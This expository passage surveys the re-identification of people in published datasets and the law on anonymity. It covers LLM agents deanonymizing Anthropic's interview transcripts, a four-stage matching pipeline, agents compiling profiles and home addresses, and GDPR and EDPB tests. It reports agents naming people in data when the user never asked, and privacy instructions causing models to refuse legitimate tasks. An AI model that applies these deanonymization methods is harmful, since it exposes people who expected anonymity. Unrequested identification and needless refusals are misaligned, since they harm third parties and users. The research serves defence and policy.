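Software trained on the majority's answers may therefore reflect some groups' judgements better than others'. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge dataset creators to publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and to add demographic details "when viable to do so responsibly". The argument is strong for subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech, because nobody can recover the disagreements from the majority's answers alone.

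Their own data shows how hard the condition can be to meet. The dataset about positive and negative language had 1,481 annotators, but only four were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, two were Middle Eastern and one was non-binary. One column is enough to identify the non-binary annotator within the dataset. The researchers left groups with fewer than 50 members out of their comparison because they were too small to analyse, so the most identifying details added nothing to it. However, merging small groups into "other" would hide the minority views that the release is supposed to preserve.

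### One woman in a pool of twelve

Small pools are common, and one of the three datasets had only 18 annotators. Suppose a research group pays twelve people to mark online comments about religion and politics as offensive or acceptable. It publishes every label with a random annotator code, and lists each annotator's age band, gender and country:

| Age band | Gender | Country | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
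| Under 45 | Woman | Kenya | 3 |
| Under 45 | Man | Kenya | 2 |
| Under 45 | Woman | India | 2 |
| 45 or over | Woman | India | 2 |
| 45 or over | Man | Kenya | 2 |
| 45 or over | Woman | Kenya | 1 |

The columns for gender, country and age together single out one woman, and her annotator code links her to every judgement she made. Eight of the annotators are women, eight live in Kenya and five are 45 or over, so no single column identifies anyone. Any two columns still leave at least two people in each group.

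Kenya has millions of women over 45, but that protects an annotator there who is described only that way from identification only by people who don't know who worked on the project. A colleague might know, and so might anyone who reads the acknowledgements. Pilán and colleagues, like many researchers, thank their annotators by name, which gives readers a complete list of the twelve law students. Those students' decisions about what to mask in a court judgment reveal little about them, but five hundred decisions about which remarks on religion are offensive could cause the woman in Kenya trouble with her family or employer.

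Removing the age column would put the annotators into three groups of four: women in Kenya, men in Kenya and women in India. Removing gender or country instead would leave some groups of two. Another option is to publish the labels openly and give the demographic details only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Publishing the demographic details only as a separate table of totals would be safer still, but then nobody could study whether older and younger annotators disagreed.

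None of these measures hides the labels. Each comment acts as a separate column, like a film in the Netflix data, so someone who remembers how the woman judged a few unusual comments may be able to find her code without knowing her age, gender or country.

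## Language models that search for the person, 2025 and 2026

In 2023, language models inferred Reddit users' home towns and ages from their posts, but someone still had to find the person who fitted each profile. By late 2025, a model with web search could do that too. Such an agent runs a search, reads the results, decides what to look for next and compares what it finds with the original text. During 2026, several research teams tested these agents on the same public dataset of interviews from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

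### A release of 1,250 interviews

Anthropic (2025) had a version of Claude interview 1,250 people about how they use AI at work. The company recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists through platforms for paid online tasks. Each written interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes. On 4 December the company published all the transcripts, with some details redacted, and reported that every participant had agreed to this.

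*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) concentrated on the scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent research project from the initial idea to the final output. Only a few people may have worked on each project, and any resulting publication lists their names.

Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had one model pick out the interviews that discussed published work, which left 24. A second model, with web search, looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match. Seven interviews received the highest rating. Li compared them with the publications herself and accepted six because details such as methods, results, timelines and teams agreed. The project in the seventh was probably still under review, so its paper may not have been published yet.

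Some of the six works were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates, although what the interviewee said about their own role may narrow them down. Li succeeded with 25% of the interviews she searched for, but these successes covered about 5% of the 125 scientists. She did not test the other 1,125 people.

Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50, so one pass over the 24 interviews cost less than $12. Each verified match in the test on Google's search data cost roughly €105. Li's figure leaves out the time she spent checking, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, many people might pay fifty cents to satisfy their curiosity about a stranger, which few would do for €105.

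Interviews about work can be sensitive. Some participants criticised their colleagues, admitted doubts about their technical skills or described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules. One fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process," and in Anthropic's own analysis, 69% of the general workforce group mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work.

### "An additional courtesy"

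Li wrote to Anthropic on 5 December, suggesting that it hide the dataset, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. According to Li, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of the raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they preferred anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company then changed the dataset's description on Hugging Face to clarify that the consent covered the release of raw transcripts. By 8 January 2026 it had taken no further action.

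A spokesperson later gave a similar answer in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, adding that the company follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

The reply is coherent, though limited. Anthropic relied on consent and does not regard its redaction as a safeguard, so it is not claiming that the data is anonymous. On that view, the answer to the datasheet's question about whether individuals can be identified is yes.

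It is less clear that the participants understood this. Li quotes the interviewer assuring people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept this promise in that it named nobody, but a participant could easily have taken it to mean that nobody would be able to identify them. Anthropic had not published the full consent process, so outsiders could not check what else it told participants.

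The advice to leave out identifying details was also hard to follow, because the interviewer asked scientists for the details that later identified some of them, and follow-up questions drew out more. Li told Northeastern University that people share information gradually in such conversations and may not realise how much they have disclosed.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports on a later, larger set of interviews, in which 80,508 users in 159 countries took part in December 2025. Anthropic had told them that it might publish "anonymized responses". For interviews since 23 March 2026, it instead refers to "de-identified" responses, which it may publish in line with choices that participants make during the session. "De-identified" is more accurate, and NIST prefers it.

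### From a forum account to a name

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a February 2026 study by Simon Lermen and colleagues, tested another agent on the same scientists. The agent named 11 of the 33 who had talked about past research. The researchers accepted nine matches and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. They could not fully verify the nine, so they also ran tests in which they knew the right answers.

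For one of these, they found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn page. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and account handles, but kept universities, interests and other details that many people share. The agent then searched the web for the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. In nearly all the remaining cases it gave no name. Each search cost $1 to $4.

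Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to stay anonymous, and they have probably written more freely about their work than someone who is. Two small tests on Reddit users suggest that identification depends heavily on what people post. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers in software, because many of the comments in the software group could have come from almost any engineer.

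For a larger test, the researchers replaced the open web with a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and tried to find the accounts of 987 people, starting from their LinkedIn profiles. The method has four stages:

1. A model extracts facts about each person from what they have written.
2. Software converts each set of facts into a list of numbers, so that similar people have similar lists, and selects the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
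3. A model compares these candidates and chooses one or none, and a more capable model checks the choice.
4. The second model rates its confidence, and the attacker discards every match below a chosen threshold.

The method found 45.1% of the 987 people at a threshold where 99% of its matches were right. An adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. The similarity search alone found only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from letting models read and compare the shortlist.

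The 0.1% is a weak baseline, however, because the Netflix method was designed for film ratings and was applied here to 332 yes-or-no facts, such as employers and programming languages. The 45.1% may also be less reliable than it looks, since the paper's analysis of different pool sizes gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test.

Being among a large number of accounts gave people only modest protection. At 90% precision, the method found 68% of the targets among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. The amount a person had written made a bigger difference. In a separate test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two sets and tried to match the sets. At the same precision, they linked 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

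Lermen and colleagues expect an attacker to find fewer people among ordinary accounts, but see no reason for wrong guesses to become more common. Even if they are right, a smaller share of the attacker's names would be correct, because many people have no public page. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 people in a dataset can be found online. If the agent does as well on those 100 as it did on the Hacker News users, it names 67 correctly and 7 wrongly. If it also gives a wrong name for 5% of the other 900, that adds 45 errors, and only 56% of its names are right. An attacker can raise that share by accepting only the most confident matches, but will then find fewer people.

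### Interviews with known answers

Nobody outside the project knows for certain who gave Anthropic's interviews, so researchers cannot count the people an agent fails to find. For *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) therefore created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit under their own names and linked to pages about themselves. A model wrote each interview using facts from those pages, following questions typical of Anthropic's, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty people who tried to tell artificial interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

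The researchers then told fifteen configurations of language models to identify the speakers. They kept the original Reddit forum out of the search results. The five best configurations each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the speakers. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a dataset's creator cannot rely on an AI company to notice and stop such searches.

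Finding a page about the person was the hard part. Once the right name appeared in the search results, the models picked it out 91% of the time. This may explain why people in some occupations were much easier to identify than others. When only confident answers are counted, the models identified an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. A professor's university, research topic and publications are easy to search for and together usually fit one person, whereas an actor shares each film with the rest of the cast.

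Removing pages from the web would not have protected everyone. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the speakers without searching the web, evidently from what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li also used a smaller model to look for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews. In the first pass, the model gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 cases it had only found Anthropic's dataset online, and in three a business. The researchers repeated the search up to four times for each interview that led to a named person. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, at least twice with high confidence. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

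### Reading 3.4% and 48% together

The figures differ by a factor of fourteen because they measure different things. The 48% is how often a capable agent succeeds when there is something to find. Everyone in that test had public pages about themselves, and the interviews drew on those pages. The rate is likely to be lower among ordinary participants, many of whom have little about their work online.

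The 3.4% figure comes from real participants, so it is a better guide to the share of people a stranger with an inexpensive model might identify in a release like Anthropic's. But it could be too high, because an agent can make the same mistake in several runs, and Wen and Li had no list of names to check the agent's answers against. It could also be too low, because nobody knows how many people the agent missed.

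If an agent finds about 48% of the people who can be found, as in the artificial interviews, 43 correct matches would imply about 90 such people among the 1,250, or 7%. This is only a rough illustration, because the two tests used different models and interviewees.

The low rate does not justify stating in a dataset's documentation that individuals cannot be identified. The 3.4% is an average, and the risk may be almost zero for a trucking dispatcher but high for a scientist with a distinctive thesis. Wen and Li found a higher rate among the scientists than in the other two groups.

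### What redaction leaves

Wen and Li also tested whether further editing would protect the speakers in their artificial interviews. They gave 143 of them to twelve configurations, before and after each kind of treatment:

| Treatment | Speakers identified, on average |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 75.1% |
| Masking with Microsoft's Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
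| Deleting passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Replacing facts with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one configuration could still identify the speaker in 85.3% of these 143 interviews. The researchers had chosen them from interviews whose speakers at least one configuration had already identified, so the figure measures how often masking failed for people known to be at risk, not how often it would fail across all interviews.

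The test was also hard for Presidio, which changed only 0.42% of the characters. The researchers had already removed the names, and the remaining clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a time period. Paraphrasing helped more, although it left the facts in place.

Adding false details worked slightly better than anything else and stopped every configuration from identifying 44 of the 143 speakers. In some of the other cases, the models treated a false detail as a transcription error because it contradicted the rest of the interview, and kept the right name. The method also damages the data. If some teachers have been changed to nurses, a researcher cannot rely on the interviews to learn how nurses use AI.

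Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, ran a similar comparison on real interviews. They used 53 of Anthropic's transcripts that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Their method, AURA, first has a model with web search list the details in a transcript that could identify the speaker. Other models then mask the passages that reveal those details, write several possible replacements and choose the version that reveals least, breaking ties by the amount of useful content.

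To measure usefulness, the researchers checked how often a model could still recover a fact about the speaker together with a point the speaker had made. They attacked each version with three different models:

| Treatment | Interviews still matched, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| The rewriting method of Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
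| Word-by-word differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA was clearly the best compromise, but it offers no formal guarantee, and the results depended on the attacker. Versions that kept one model from matching anyone still let another match six or seven people. Repeated searches can also give different answers, so some of the failed searches may have been luck. Even with no matches in 53 interviews, the true match rate for that attacker could plausibly be as high as 5.5%, since at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no matches (0.945^53).

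Differential privacy again worked poorly on the text, because even the weak guarantee of ε = 10 per word left nothing a researcher could use.

Redaction may work better for other kinds of text. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) reports on a study of German clinical documents that used fifteen detectors to find identifying passages. Maier concludes that, with enough detectors working together, replacing those passages with pseudonyms has become "very safe". This need not conflict with the interview results, because a web search has less to match against hospital records, which few patients publish, than against interviews with scientists, who publish their projects under their own names.

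### Matches that nobody requested

The researchers in the interview tests set out to identify people. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents also identify people during ordinary work. The researchers created pairs of tables, one anonymous and one not. Each table covered ten people, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one scenario, a user wanted to know whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more.

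When the user had not asked for anyone's identity, Claude 4.5 still worked out which anonymous record belonged to the person in both tables in 77% of cases, compared with 40% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 13% for its GPT-5. When the user asked for people who appeared in both tables, the rates rose to 92% for Claude 4.5, 48% for o4-mini and 85% for GPT-5.

The test makes such matches fairly likely, because the tables were tiny and the researchers chose only tasks that needed both of them, so comparing the records was a natural first step. But analysts often combine a public dataset with their own customer files, and this result suggests that they could learn someone's name without trying to. The EDPB's warning that people sometimes identify others by accident therefore also applies to the software analysts use.

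An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's rate of unrequested matches from 77% to 7%, with little loss of performance on the task. But when users named a person and asked the model to find them, the same instruction more than halved its score for completing the task, because the model also refused legitimate work. Wen and Li found another weakness in such instructions, since the right name had already appeared in the model's search results in 37% of the responses that withheld a name. The creator of a public dataset also cannot control what instructions other people give their models.

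Ko and colleagues also tried agents on two of the releases from 2006. Given two film ratings containing errors and 1,000 Netflix records, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time without a specially written matching program, and Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time. The original method found it 60% of the time when the researchers allowed for date errors as large as those they had introduced.

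The researchers excluded AOL search histories in which users had searched for themselves, then selected 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests kept recurring. An agent with web search linked ten of them to specific people. The researchers found public records that supported each match but could not be certain of the identities. Still, in 2006 AOL's spokesman knew of only one user who had been identified, and the files have not changed since.

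They confirmed one result more firmly. They masked the names in 30 ChatGPT conversations from at most twelve users in their own research group and gave the conversations to an agent. The agent combined clues about location, employer, research topic and career dates, and correctly named one member of the group. The other conversations did not lead to a specific person.

### After a match, right or wrong

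A correct match can reveal far more about someone than the interview did. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had agents answer intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers. The agents did as well as professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. One agent worked out a home address from a family's e-mail domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. Volunteers rated the files that an agent had compiled on them as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the time a person would need to compile one was 30 hours.

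A wrong match attributes someone else's words to a person who may never have been in the dataset. In Wen and Li's search of the real interviews, 72 transcripts led to a named individual and went through the repeated searches, which 30 of them failed. Some of those 30 names may have been right, but someone who searched only once could not have told which.

For the six strongest configurations with web search, keeping only the answers that the model rated as confident raised the share of correct names in the artificial interviews from 18–45% to 89–97%. The remaining errors may be more harmful than those removed, because the model's confidence gives readers a reason to believe them.

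Suppose an agent links an interview to the wrong chemist, and the real interviewee had complained about a supervisor and described pasting confidential data into a chatbot. The chemist can deny giving the interview, but this would prove little, because the real interviewee could deny it too. Only the real interviewee can settle the matter, and they would have to give up their anonymity to do so. Anthropic's argument that participants agreed to the release also does not apply to the chemist, who never signed a consent form.

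The most effective edit in the AgentDoxx comparison, replacing true details with false ones, could add to this problem. If a publisher changes a speaker's town, employer or speciality, the new combination may describe somebody else. The publisher would first have to check that the false details do not fit a real person, by running the same kind of search that an attacker would.

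## Legal tests of anonymity, from US health rules to the EU draft of 2026

Calling an interview anonymous has legal consequences. EU data-protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so a publisher that uses the word wrongly may be breaking rules it thinks don't apply. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that was not anonymous. US health law lets publishers either delete a list of details or have an expert judge the risk. EU law has no such list, and whether data counts as anonymous depends on what somebody could do with the data that remains.

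### Two routes in US health law

The main US rules on medical privacy come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. They apply to hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. They don't cover a research group that collects restaurant reviews, even if the reviewers mention their illnesses.

The US health department (HHS) describes two ways to de-identify records in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under the first, Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, e-mail addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. It must also remove every part of a date except the year, and places smaller than a state, with a limited exception for three-digit ZIP codes (Henry, 2024, *HIPAA De-Identification Guide*). According to JD Supra,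 the list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Finally, the organisation must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone, alone or in combination with other data.

The list works well for the kind of table that exposed Governor Weld, because it removes the day and month of birth and most of the ZIP code.

Safe Harbor is harder to apply to free text. Suppose the reviewer from Port Ellery becomes a patient, and her doctor types: "Moved to Port Ellery three years ago to run the dialysis unit. Collapsed at her birthday dinner on 14 March 2025." The hospital has to remove the town, the day and the month. The list doesn't specifically name her job, but its last item covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, and running a dialysis unit may well qualify. Redaction software would miss this,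 so somebody has to read the note to catch it. The condition about actual knowledge helps little, because it concerns what the hospital already knows and gives it no reason to search the web for what a reader might find. The list also leaves out people with no tie to the patient, so if the note mentioned a waiter with a swallow tattoo, Safe Harbor would not protect him.

The second route can deal with such details. According to Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI*, a qualified expert must use statistical or scientific principles to determine that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert must also document the methods and results. But "very small" has no fixed value, and experts can disagree widely, as they did over the Heritage Health Prize. HHS accepts that both routes leave some risk.

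### How the EU test developed

The EU's GDPR covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the data's holder "or by another person", given the cost, time and technology available. Much of the later argument has been about who that other person might be.

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, published an opinion on anonymisation under the older directive, which had a similar test. The opinion introduced three questions: whether a reader can single out a person, link records about them, or infer something about them. It treated detailed records with the names removed as personal data for everyone who received them if the original holder kept the raw data.

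The EU's Court of Justice paid more attention to what each party could do in practice. In *Breyer* (2016), the German government had stored the IP addresses of visitors to its websites. It could not name the visitors, but their internet providers could. The Court held that the addresses could be personal data for the government if it had legal means of getting the names, for instance after a cyberattack. It also held that a means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

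Two later judgments matter more to people who publish data. In a 2023 case about vehicle information, the Court held that data can become personal when its holder makes it available to someone who can identify the person it relates to. It is then personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder. *OC v Commission* (2024) concerned an EU body's press release about a person it did not name. The Court examined whether readers could identify the person using information from the internet, and the EDPB notes that those readers included investigative journalists.

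### The comments sent to Deloitte

The data sharing in *EDPS v SRB* resembles many releases of coded text. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, wrote off the shares of Banco Popular and arranged its sale. It later invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could connect the codes to names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed.

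In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) shared with Deloitte remained personal data for the SRB, which had the writers' names. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither reverse the pseudonymisation nor identify the writers in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other data. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions.

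The second condition is hard to meet with original writing, because a recipient can search for the text or compare it with signed texts. The SRB's comments were unusual in this respect. Its software found that 20,101 of them were identical to others, and wording that many people have used does not identify a single author.

The SRB still lost on the duty to inform people, because that duty applies when an organisation collects the data, so only the SRB's own ability to identify the writers mattered. The Court also held that the EDPS did not have to examine whether each comment concerned its author, since personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the people who hold them, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). A dataset creator therefore cannot easily argue that restaurant reviews are only about restaurants. The same reasoning probably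 extends to an annotator's judgements about which comments are offensive.

### Three criteria in the draft guidelines

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 build on this judgment and update the 2014 opinion. For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be "insignificant" but need not be zero, and the EDPB sets no numerical threshold. Data can relate to people without describing them directly. For example, taxi locations recorded to plan routes also relate to the drivers, because they show when a driver takes a break.

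The draft replaces the three questions of 2014 with three criteria. A dataset meets *No Record Isolation* if no combination of values belongs to only one person. This amounts to k-anonymity with k = 2 across every column, including the sensitive ones. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) gives the example of a staff table in which only one person is a part-time director in the legal department in a certain salary band. A record means everything known to relate to one person, even if it fills many rows, so all the reviews under code R-20418 count as one record. Aggarwal's calculations suggest that almost any dataset with many facts about each person will fail this criterion.

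According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), data fails the *No Linkage* test if someone can match a record, "with certainty or high likelihood", to one about the same person in another dataset. In an example that PPC Land describes, a board-game shop removes names from its purchase records, but the records can be matched to lists of games that customers post on a public website. The EDPB warns that it is hard to know whether added noise will prevent such matching, and cites the Netflix attack. An opinion survey may pass if it has no demographic questions and people have not given the same answers elsewhere. Text copied from the web will usually fail because it can be matched to the original page.

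Data meets the *No Inference* criterion if nobody can use it to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person. Totals can fail this test. If six engineers earn €550,000 in total and five of them earn €480,000, the sixth earns €70,000. If every member of a team answers a survey and nobody gives the company culture more than 3 out of 5, the manager knows that each of them is critical of it. The criterion also applies to artificial data and trained models if someone can query them to learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own data.

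A dataset that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous. One that fails a criterion needs more analysis, but isn't automatically personal data. If a record is unique, the publisher checks whether anyone could use it to single out a real person. The cinema survey could still pass at this step. If a record matches one elsewhere, the publisher tests the combined information again. A match on sex, birth year and shortened postcode might identify nobody, but if the other dataset includes a name, the data is personal. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that the first criterion used to be called "No Singling Out".

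### Two ways to apply the criteria

Under the *simplified approach*, a publisher ignores differences between possible readers and assumes that somebody will be able to use any method of identification that exists. This caution may lead the publisher to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB stresses that the approach is not a separate legal standard, so a critic cannot use it to prove that a publisher is breaking the law.

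Under the *contextual approach*, the publisher considers each party who might get the data and what that party could do. This follows the law more closely, but a publisher who overlooks what someone knows may wrongly call personal data anonymous. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach, then using the contextual one to examine any methods of identification found in the first step.

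In one of the draft's examples, a research institute has a table of patients' sex, birth year, shortened postcode and diagnosis. A friend who knew that a patient was in the table might work out that patient's diagnosis. The institute has not published the table and protects it well. It considers its own staff, the authorities, hackers and people who might receive the file by mistake, and concludes that none of them would know who the patients were. Friends would know, but the institute can leave them out of the assessment because they are extremely unlikely to obtain the table.

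### Motive, law and contract

The EDPB warns publishers not to rely on an intruder's lack of motive, but it accepts that the value of a match can matter when weighed against its cost. A match can be valuable even if it reveals nothing sensitive. For example, a person's hobby may be worth money to an advertiser.

A legal ban on identifying people carries more weight, since one can generally assume that people obey the law. This assumption no longer holds if there is evidence of a concrete risk, such as weak enforcement, large gains from breaking the ban, poorly protected data or earlier violations. The draft describes a media company that wants to share data with a public authority. The authority would not break into the company's servers to find the names, but criminals abroad might, and the company's security is out of date. The data would be anonymous for the authority but not for the criminals,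 so the company improves its security before testing the data again.

The EDPB gives contracts less weight, because the parties may change or ignore them. Contract terms can only complement technical protection and should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. Many public datasets come with a licence that forbids users from identifying anyone. Such a licence may discourage an honest researcher, but a publisher can hardly verify compliance without knowing who has downloaded the file.

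### Everyone in the dataset

A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so a low average risk is not enough. Suppose a publisher releases interviews with 10,000 people. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being identified, a regulator might consider that insignificant. If ten people are certain to be identified and the rest cannot be, the average risk is still 0.1%, but the dataset is not anonymous.

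This rule has a limit. If an attacker guesses everyone's salary and is right about one person by chance, but cannot tell which, the EDPB does not count the attack as successful. Wen and Li did more than guess when they searched Anthropic's interviews, because they repeated the search to separate the stronger matches from the weaker ones. If even one of their 43 matches is right and reliable enough to act on, the collection is not anonymous under the draft.

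The rule is strict, and Yakowitz's objection applies to it, since the most talkative people in a dataset determine the status of the whole. But the GDPR still allows the use of personal data, provided there is a legal basis and other safeguards. A publisher can also separate the records, for example by releasing the dispatchers' interviews openly and restricting access to the scientists'.

### A file anyone can download

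Publication removes most of the advantages of the contextual approach. If the research institute put its table on a website, the patients' friends could download it, so there would no longer be a reason to leave them out. Employers, insurers and journalists could also download it, each with their own knowledge. The two approaches then lead to nearly the same result.

The Port Ellery record fails all three criteria:

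| Criterion | Why the record fails |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No other reviewer mentions the same job, illness and dinner |
| No Linkage | The review may still be online, and the hospital's website may name the head of the dialysis unit |
| No Inference | A reader who recognises her learns that she has coeliac disease |

The further analysis would not make the data anonymous, because the hospital's page supplies a name. The whole dataset would then be personal data, including the reviews that contain only "nice soup", unless the group handled those reviews separately.

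This holds even though the reviews were already public. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, confirms that the GDPR applies when someone collects personal data from public websites. It suggests anonymising the data afterwards, among other measures.

A publisher also cannot simply copy the measures that the European Commission proposed for Google's search data. Talus (2026), the EDPB chair, told the Commission that those measures were specific to one legal setting and might not be enough elsewhere. Rival search engines would receive Google's data under binding conditions, but users of a public dataset may not have agreed to any.

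The draft also affects documentation, because the EDPB tells organisations not to describe data as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable. It evidently thinks readers will take even "de-identified", the more cautious word, as a guarantee that people cannot be identified.

### The motivated intruder

The UK kept the GDPR's test after leaving the EU. To apply it, the UK regulator, the ICO, tells publishers to assess whether a *motivated intruder*, someone who wants to identify a person in the data, would probably succeed. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the target. The ICO now includes AI chatbots in its list of the intruder's likely sources.

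The ICO's motivated intruder test avoids the argument about motive by assuming that the intruder has one. The ICO's examples include estranged partners, stalkers, industrial spies, and researchers trying to show that the anonymisation is weak. For valuable data, a publisher should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to commit crimes. Some professionals, such as doctors, are unlikely to be intruders because they have a duty of confidentiality, but the publisher should consider what might tempt them to break it.

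A lucky guess does not count as identification. The ICO describes a bike-sharing company that publishes the total distance each bike has travelled, with some random noise added. Someone might guess that a keen cyclist they know contributed to a high total, but they could not be sure, because many bikes have similar totals. An agent that names the only head of a dialysis unit in a small town has much better grounds for its answer.

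The ICO expects a "very robust" approach to public releases because the publisher loses control of the data. The answer can also change over time. In one ICO example, a public authority releases statistics about participants in a programme for three years but refuses in the fourth, after the programme has shrunk and attracted press coverage. The guidance is under review after a change in UK law in June 2025. The test's main weakness is that its result depends on whether one imagines a stranger or, say, a nurse on the reviewer's own unit.

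### For and against the contextual view

The Court gave a practical reason for judging data from each holder's position. An organisation cannot carry out some data-protection duties, such as telling people how their data is used, if it has no way of knowing who they are. If pseudonymised data were personal for everyone, the part of the law about realistic means of identification would also have no effect. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata adds that the important question about a unique record is whether the holder can use it to treat someone differently.

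The argument against the contextual view is that it lets organisations avoid data protection law. The EDPB argued before the Court that a company could send pseudonymised data to a partner, who could then share it, publish it or send it abroad without restriction. The Court answered that the data becomes personal again if it goes to someone who may be able to identify people. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires somebody to notice the transfer and assess the new recipient.

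National Law Review raises a different concern, that companies can track and profile people through persistent codes without learning their names. This objection is weaker against the EDPB's version of the contextual view, which already counts such people as identified. But at a meeting in December 2025, some participants asked the EDPB to reconsider the singling-out criterion, while others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because advertisers use them to target people (EDPB, 2026).

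*Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes a British case in which attackers took details of more than 5.6 million payment cards from the retailer DSG, mostly without the holders' names. DSG argued that the data was not personal in the attackers' hands, so DSG had no duty to protect the data from them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in February 2026 because DSG could identify the customers, who could still suffer harm.

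In the same month, France's highest administrative court considered the case of a company that held coded records of 4 million patients and 78 million pharmacy customer codes. The records included ages, diagnoses, medicines and sometimes the exact time of a visit. The French regulator had shown that an ordinary spreadsheet was enough to reconstruct individuals' treatment, and the court agreed that the data was not anonymous, even though nobody had been named. Stalla-Bourdillon is also sceptical of claims that free text in search logs becomes anonymous once a publisher removes direct identifiers and generalises a few others.

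The contextual view is persuasive when the data goes to a few known recipients who work under real controls, as Deloitte did. It is of little use to the publisher of an open dataset, who has no such recipients to assess.

### The proposed new definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Omnibus as a package to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacked means reasonably likely to identify the person. The Commission presented this as writing the SRB judgment into law.

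The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the draft went further than the judgment. According to PPC Land, they singled out a clause under which data would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. Under the judgment, however, data can become personal for its holder when the holder gives it to such a recipient.

The difference would matter for public datasets. Suppose a research group receives coded medical bills, cannot identify any patients and puts the file online. An insurer then downloads it and finds its own customers, as could have happened with the Australian bills. The bills were personal data for the group when it published them under present case law, but under the proposed clause the group could argue that they were not, and that its GDPR duties had never applied.

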